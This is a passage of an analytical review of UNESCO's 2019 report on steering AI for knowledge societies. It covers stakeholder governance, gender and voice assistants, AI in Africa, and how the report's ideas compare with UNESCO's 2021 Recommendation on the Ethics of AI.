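The report takes its standards for shared governance from a study of internet governance that UNESCO commissioned in 2017. The study's cases included KICTANet, a policy network in Kenya, and the drafting of Brazil's civil rights law for the internet. Under these standards, organisers should include groups that usually lack money or a voice, seek different viewpoints, and let everyone take part equally at every stage. Participants should agree on working methods, declare their interests and affiliations, and be safe from reprisals and breaches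 of privacy. The process should adapt to local needs and changing technology, and it should include evaluation of its results and reasons for accepting or rejecting proposals.

That makes nine values by the report's count. An earlier leaflet by Hu and colleagues previewing their research listed eleven, including "well-informed" and "timely". It is a pity these two disappeared, since AI changes quickly and the companies that build it know much more about it than most other participants.

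The main difficulty with such forums is inequality between participants. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Companies of that size can send specialists to every meeting, while a small charity may struggle to pay for one flight. A government can also hold a consultation, do what it had already planned, and point out that civil society took part.

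*Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* notes that decisions tend to neglect human rights when civil society groups can't afford to participate fully, and that companies weaken a process by staying away or hiding their role in it. The report recommends dedicated funding for weaker groups and an independent appeal for people who feel that nobody listened. However, it accepts that participants' responsibilities may differ in the final decision. Equal participation therefore means an equal chance to speak, and the report offers no means of making a powerful participant yield.

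The report gives states three options: consult more widely, help different groups take part in international forums, or adopt an explicit legal framework for multi-stakeholder decisions and monitoring. The legal framework is the most useful because a law could oblige officials to consult. None of the options includes the funding that the chapter describes as necessary. The report also adapts some questions from the ROAM-X indicators, such as whether a government involves other groups in its policy on global AI governance, but a government could answer yes to that even if it had consulted only a few people once.

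### Women in AI, voice assistants and deepfakes

The chapter on gender relies heavily on *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 publication by UNESCO and the EQUALS Skills Coalition. It first reports that men made up 85 per cent of people working in machine learning in 2018 and 88 per cent of contributors to three leading conferences. Silicon Valley recruiters estimated that women were less than 1 per cent of applicants for technical AI jobs, but this is hard to reconcile with the other two figures and probably deserves less weight.

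Several findings count against the idea that women lack ability in computing. The first computing jobs went largely to women because employers considered programming meticulous work that suited them. In an international test of computer skills, girls scored higher than boys but rated their own ability lower. Women make up 40 to 50 per cent of ICT students in Arab countries, compared with less than 25 per cent in Europe, although many of the Arab graduates don't use their skills at work. In Western countries, women were more than twice as likely as men to leave the technology industry, a problem that teaching more girls to code would not solve. Stanford HAI found in 2026 that no country had made meaningful progress on the gender gap in AI talent since 2010.

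The report argues that a workforce with so few women is more likely to overlook bias in its products, such as the errors in face analysis described earlier. It also covers risks to lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and intersex people. One study claimed that software could tell gay from heterosexual men by their faces in 81 per cent of cases, but a later study suggested that the software was detecting differences in grooming and lifestyle. The report rightly points out that such software is dangerous even if it doesn't work, because a wrong guess can still expose someone to prosecution where homosexuality is illegal. Mistakes of this kind also don't meet Collingridge's standard that errors should be easy to correct afterwards.

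Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and similar voice assistants came with female personas. The authors argue that this reinforces an old association between women and obliging service work, especially for children who grow up giving orders to a woman's voice. They reproduce a test from 2017 in which the news site Quartz made sexual remarks to four assistants. These were some of the replies:

| Assistant | "You're hot" | "You're pretty" | "You're a slut" | "You're a naughty girl" |
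|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | "You say that to all the virtual assistants" | "Where have I heard this before?" | "I'd blush if I could"; "There's no need for that" | "I just don't get this whole gender thing" |
| Alexa | "That's nice of you to say" | "That's really nice, thanks!" | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | "I'm not sure what you meant by that question" |
| Cortana | "Beauty is in the photoreceptors of the beholder" | Web search | Web search | "Maybe a nanosecond nap would help" |
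| Google Home | Joke about hot data centres | "This plastic looks great, doesn't it?" | "I don't understand" | "I don't understand" |

Alexa thanked the user for an insult, and Siri was sometimes flirtatious and sometimes mildly disapproving. It is reasonable to call this bad design, but the evidence that it changes how people treat women is weaker. The report cites research showing that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them, which makes the effect plausible, but it cites no study that followed users of voice assistants. It also mentions Q, a genderless voice released in March 2019, as one alternative.

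Deepfake pornography does harm much more directly. It uses AI to put a person's face on someone else's body without consent, and most of the known victims were women. By 2019 people were selling face swaps for less than a dollar, and the Huffington Post had found at least six non-celebrity victims. Victims described shock and feared for their jobs and relationships. Reddit, Twitter and Pornhub had banned the videos, but companies could not reliably identify them, so the report calls quick and complete removal "essential".

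The report gives states five options on gender. One is to ensure that AI respects the human rights of women and gender non-conforming people. The other four concern skills and careers: funding for diversity programmes, ICT teaching in schools, scholarships, and targets for women in education and technology ministries. These four are worthwhile, but none of the five options includes a legal duty to take down pornographic videos that use a woman's face, which the women in them need.

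### AI in Africa

Chapter 6 is more hopeful, but it begins with a warning that African countries could end up supplying data and trained people to the rest of the world and buying back the finished technology. Most had not met the African Union's target of spending 1 per cent of national income on research and development, and only half of the continent's research investment came from within Africa. A 2019 index of governments' readiness for AI put 12 African countries in the top 100 and none in the top 50. Kenya ranked highest of the 12, followed by Tunisia, Mauritius, South Africa and Ghana.

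Several African governments had nevertheless begun working on AI. Mauritius published an AI strategy in 2018 that recommended a national AI council. Kenya's task force on AI and blockchain had reported on uses such as fighting corruption and improving public services. Tunisia had begun work on a policy, Morocco had set aside 50 million dirhams for research, and Nigeria had approved a robotics and AI agency. Most of these were plans or new institutions, so there were few results to judge. Only 14 of 55 African countries had signed the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection, which is worrying given the report's hope that the continent will produce more data.

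Most of the practical examples come from companies and universities. Researchers at Makerere University in Uganda developed software that examines blood samples for malaria with a mobile phone, which could cut diagnosis from 30 minutes to as little as two. A chatbot in Lagos gives directions and fares for public transport. The report's table of such projects has 12 entries, all from Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa or Uganda, and many of the descriptions come from the projects' own websites. One project, FarmDrive in Kenya, helps small farmers get loans by giving lenders data on their land, location and crops, which lenders use to help set interest rates. The first chapter explains that using data like this can disadvantage women, who would get worse terms wherever they farm smaller plots, but the report doesn't consider whether this happens with FarmDrive.

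The report's evidence on training is stronger. AI Saturday Lagos taught over 150 people in free courses, each lasting 16 consecutive Saturdays. A new master's programme in Kigali, funded by Google and Facebook, took 30 students from ten countries in its first year, 43 per cent of them women. Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African conference, gave researchers somewhere to meet when high costs and visa refusals kept them away from conferences elsewhere. These programmes are small for a continent of more than a billion people, but their organisers are working on the skills shortage without waiting for a national strategy.

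Africa has more than 2,000 languages, while ten languages accounted for about 82 per cent of online content in 2015. The report says that tools already existed to translate thousands of African languages, and that one platform, OBTranslate, covered over 2,000. This is hard to believe, because translation software learns from text and many languages have little text online. The same passage says that existing speech and language technology served only two of South Africa's 11 official languages well, English and Afrikaans. The report is more credible on smaller projects, such as South African research on speech recognition for language learning and a translation project that grew out of the 2018 Indaba.

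The chapter gives states seven options. Three are to write AI strategies that follow the ROAM principles, with funding and monitoring attached, to invest in science education, and to move towards the 1 per cent target. The other four concern business research, help with intellectual property, links between universities and companies, and measures against brain drain. None of the seven mentions African languages. The report also calls for a systematic study of what African governments need, and UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey in Africa* later took up this suggestion.

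### The overall options

Chapter 7 proposes that UNESCO base its own position on AI on the ROAM principles, and ends with 21 options addressed to "all stakeholders". Many repeat earlier advice. Under the most concrete option, which deals with algorithms, organisations should disclose a system's purpose before they use it, check afterwards that it does what they intended, and be open about the data behind it. People should also be able to ask how a system processes their information. This would put Collingridge's idea of monitoring into practice, since people need to know what a system was for to tell whether it has gone wrong.

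Another option is for open data to comply with data protection law, a safeguard missing from the earlier advice to states. But this option is addressed to everyone, from ministries to the media, although only a legislature can pass such a law.

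## What became of the report's ideas from 2020 to 2026

Six days before the report's launch in Berlin, UNESCO's member states decided to prepare a Recommendation on AI ethics, so the report did not cause that decision. Some delegates may have known its argument from the summary UNESCO presented in March 2019, but the technical basis for their discussion was the COMEST study. The report could still have shaped the Recommendation's wording, which can be checked against the surviving drafts.

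### Drafting and negotiation

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The pandemic forced them to work online, and they finished a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August. The experts' revised text, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reports more than 800 online responses, about 1,000 people in regional meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments.

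Governments had until the end of December to respond. Only 48 member states did so, about a quarter of the total. UNESCO's staff worked the comments into a new draft, which they sent out in March 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the negotiation that followed. Experts from 102 states met online for a week in April but got through only a small part of the text, so they held another 12 days of informal talks and went through more than 300 amendments. On 25 June they approved UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), and the General Conference adopted it on 23 November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was only an observer because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

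The negotiators changed the substance as well as the wording of the September 2020 draft, which had given people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision. Some states wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so the final text says only that people "should be fully informed". But it adds that they should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights and put their case to a staff member who can correct the decision. These additions would probably help a rejected loan applicant more than a bare right to know that software was involved.

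### Where the drafts mention ROAM and the report

One document in the drafting process names the report. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a background paper given to the experts in April 2020, calls Internet Universality "a strong foundation" for principles on AI and mentions the report as a sign that ROAM is useful for assessing AI. It also echoes the report's title when it describes the principles as guiding people in "steering AI for knowledge societies".

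The same paper relies much more on COMEST. It takes all eight of its UNESCO-specific ethical concerns from the COMEST study and uses COMEST's principles as the baseline for a long table of possible principles, with ROAM's entries on rights and accessibility listed beneath them. The paper left the content and structure to the experts, so they did not have to follow any of this.

Their first text, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dropped the report, and nobody put it back:

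| Document | ROAM | COMEST study | The 2019 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background paper, April 2020 | Cited | Cited | Cited |
| First version, May 2020 | Cited | Cited | Not cited |
| Revised draft, September 2020 | Cited | Cited | Not cited |
| Adopted text, November 2021 | Cited | Cited | Not cited |

UNESCO published the adopted text as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). ROAM appears once, in the preamble's list of twelve declarations, resolutions and other instruments that the member states "noted". The section on scope cites the COMEST study as the source for what AI means for education, science, culture and communication.

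Iran asked to delete the reference to the Internet Universality Indicators from even the single mention of ROAM, arguing that states had not reached consensus on them. Other states opposed this, and the reference stayed. Iran's objection had some basis, because the full membership had endorsed only the principles and not the indicators, and the final wording lists the two endorsements separately. Iran also stated for the record that it understood "multi-stakeholder" as the 2005 Tunis text uses it, with separate roles for each group.

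This shows that ROAM had some support among governments in 2021, but not that the report was the reason. COMEST had recommended ROAM before the report came out, so the experts could have taken it from COMEST. They also worked with UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, which handles bioethics, rather than the sector that produced the report.

### The report's advice and the Recommendation compared

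Several of the report's options for states have a counterpart in the Recommendation, and many of the counterparts are stronger:

| The report's advice (2019) | The 2021 Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set transparency guidelines for automated decisions, including the government's own | Public authorities should openly assess their systems, ask whether AI is appropriate at all, and prohibit uses that would violate human rights | Strengthened |
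| Check whether discrimination law gives people a remedy against algorithms | An effective remedy should be available, and states should require developers to disclose and combat stereotyping | Strengthened |
| Create open repositories of publicly owned data | Almost the same, with source code added and separate privacy duties for states | Strengthened |
| Teach media literacy | Invest in it, and include the effects of recommender systems | Repeated |
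| Fund diversity programmes and scholarships, and set targets for women in ministries | Set aside public money and adopt a gender action plan, but no scholarships or ministry targets | Partly repeated |
| Beware that liability may push platforms to remove too much | No such warning | Absent |
| Stop people exploiting algorithms to impede elections | No mention of elections | Absent |
| Address attacks on journalists | Support for reporting on AI, but nothing on attacks | Absent |

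The open repositories are the closest match in wording. The May 2020 version recommended "data trusts", organisations that manage data on other people's behalf, and did not mention repositories. By September the experts had added repositories for data that is "publicly-funded or publicly-held", so the idea entered the draft during the summer consultation or the revision that followed. Someone who had read the report may have suggested it, but open repositories were a familiar idea in 2020 and UNESCO had 50,000 comments to draw on.

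On data commons, the Recommendation credits the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, not the report, with suggesting a "digital commons approach". Unlike the report, it makes states responsible for data commons and asks them to encourage companies to share the data they collect.

On gender, the two texts share a source. The background paper of April 2020 cites *I'd Blush If I Could*, on which much of the report's chapter on women is based. One would therefore expect similar advice on girls' education and women's careers, whether or not any of the experts had read the report.

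The September 2020 draft had ten policy areas, none of them on communication, which is odd given UNESCO's mandate. Its passages on hate speech, disinformation and the media were at the end of the area on health. By the time governments began negotiating, there was an eleventh area, on communication and information. Under it, states should ensure that platforms promptly tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal, and that users have access to "a diversity of viewpoints". The report had addressed its advice on notices and appeals to companies, so asking governments to secure them, by regulation if necessary, is an advance. But campaigners had been asking for both since the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, and the new area leaves out the report's more distinctive warning about liability. The September draft's line on disinformation during elections was also dropped.

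The report plainly advised states to protect gender non-conforming people. The final text is also weaker than the report in how it treats sexual orientation and gender identity. The September draft listed both as grounds on which nobody should suffer discrimination, but negotiators replaced this with a list that names neither and ends with "any other grounds". A court could read those words to include gay and transgender people, but a government that prosecutes them is unlikely to. Russia objected even to the phrase "gender diversity" in a paragraph about AI research, though the other states kept it.

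Africa, which has its own chapter in the report, is not named in the Recommendation. The May 2020 version had listed it among the regions with too small a part in the debate on AI ethics, but the final text refers only to low- and middle-income countries, the least developed countries and small island states. It has no counterpart to the report's advice on brain drain or on spending 1 per cent of national income on research. It does include a call for governments to make it easier for people from poorer countries to travel to AI meetings, which would help with the visa refusals the report described. A paragraph on human interconnectedness also draws on an African idea, though the text does not identify it as African. When the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph came from, the answer was Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which people are people through other people.

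### What the Recommendation added

The best-known addition is the sentence that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which was in neither 2020 draft. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. According to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*, Gabriela Ramos, who spoke for UNESCO on the Recommendation, called such technologies "invasive" and did not single out any country. The newspaper described the clause as a ban, which is too strong because states apply the text on a "voluntary" basis (Inter Press Service, 2021). The text also doesn't define mass surveillance, so a government that scans every face in a railway station can say that it is looking for criminals and that the clause doesn't apply.

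The environment has its own policy area. States should see that developers favour methods that need less data and energy, and AI should not be used where it would do disproportionate damage to the environment. The idea fairly clearly came from UNESCO's background paper, which proposed making the environment a founding value because most lists of AI principles neglected it, and from COMEST, which had raised the subject earlier.

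Another change extended the rule that humans must have the final say. The September draft applied it to matters of life and death, and the adopted text adds decisions whose effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". The addition resembles Collingridge's argument for decisions that are easy to correct, but it covers single decisions, such as deporting someone, while he was writing about whether a society can abandon a technology it has come to regret. A ministry could follow the rule in every case and still lock itself into a system that it can't afford to replace.

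Pressure from outside UNESCO also had some effect. In April 2021 Global Partners Digital (2021), a human rights group that followed the drafting, complained that the text left the relationship between ethics and human rights unclear. The September draft had included a statement that it did not equate ethics with law or human rights, but that statement is not in the final version. In August Global Partners Digital welcomed a text in which human rights were "more mainstreamed". This brought the Recommendation closer to the report, which starts from human rights law, but groups like this one had openly asked for the change and commented on successive drafts.

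The only documented influence of the report on the Recommendation is thus a mention in one background paper. The report may have had more influence through unrecorded conversations between colleagues, but nearly every similarity between the two documents has another explanation that is at least as good.

### The line within the communication sector

The UNESCO sector that produced the report took up its ideas more directly. Sibal and Neupane, who co-wrote the report, also wrote UNESCO's 2021 survey of AI needs in Africa. In 2022 UNESCO and i4Policy, a foundation that works on participatory policy-making, published a guide to involving different groups in writing AI policy. UNESCO also launched an online course for judges on AI and the rule of law, and the Loomis case is a good argument for such training. It also set out the skills that civil servants need to use AI.

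Staff who worked on the report later worked on its themes, which is better evidence of continuity than a shared vocabulary. The report's own influence is harder to establish, because Sibal and Neupane might well have surveyed African governments without it.

In December 2024 UNESCO launched revised ROAM-X indicators, adding AI and reducing the total from 303 to 125. The reduction is sensible, because a list of 303 questions favours countries with large statistical offices. Now that the indicators cover AI, countries no longer have to adapt the questions themselves.

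### Two assessments side by side

The Recommendation has its own country assessment, the "readiness assessment methodology", which it commits UNESCO to developing. The assessment helps a government judge how well its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure equip it to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO published the methodology in 2023, and by 2025 dozens of countries had started or completed an assessment. A separate tool, the ethical impact assessment, examines a single AI system.

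States deliberately kept these tools mild. The September 2020 draft included plans for a "comparative index" of national policies, but the final version leaves it out. Negotiators also inserted the word "interested", so that UNESCO assesses only countries that want it to. Russia still thought the section overemphasized evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's business. Without an index, a government has less to fear from taking part, but its citizens cannot easily see whether it is doing worse than its neighbours.

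UNESCO therefore now has two voluntary ways to examine a country's approach to AI: ROAM-X, which covers AI as part of the internet, and the readiness assessment, which covers AI directly. They overlap on data protection, skills and access. A small ministry that is mainly concerned with AI and has time for only one will probably choose the readiness assessment, because it is tied to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which member states adopted.

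UNESCO's recent statements also give the Recommendation more prominence. For its 2025–26 session, a UN commission asked UNESCO what bottlenecks it had met in using AI and data for science, and UNESCO began its answer with the work of implementing the Recommendation. The same submission describes a free, open-source app that lets students build machine-learning models, a small example of the openness and access the report called for. UNESCO still uses the older language of knowledge societies, and in its submission to the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society it took credit for introducing the concept. UNESCO has a more immediate worry about membership, because the United States rejoined in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

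### Reception outside UNESCO

Outside UNESCO, the report's readers were mainly groups that work on media and digital rights. Virtual Activism summarised its four themes and its options for action, and described it as a report on the ethics of AI, a label that fits the COMEST study better. The Global Forum for Media Development, a network of organisations that support journalism, includes it in *Policy papers and briefings*, a list of AI policy documents. Such notices suggest that campaigners found the report a handy overview, but they are weak evidence of influence, because listing a document takes no effort, while a government would have to change something to follow its advice. They also don't show that the report's evidence was checked, and errors like the wrong customs category for AI hardware are easy to miss in a summary.
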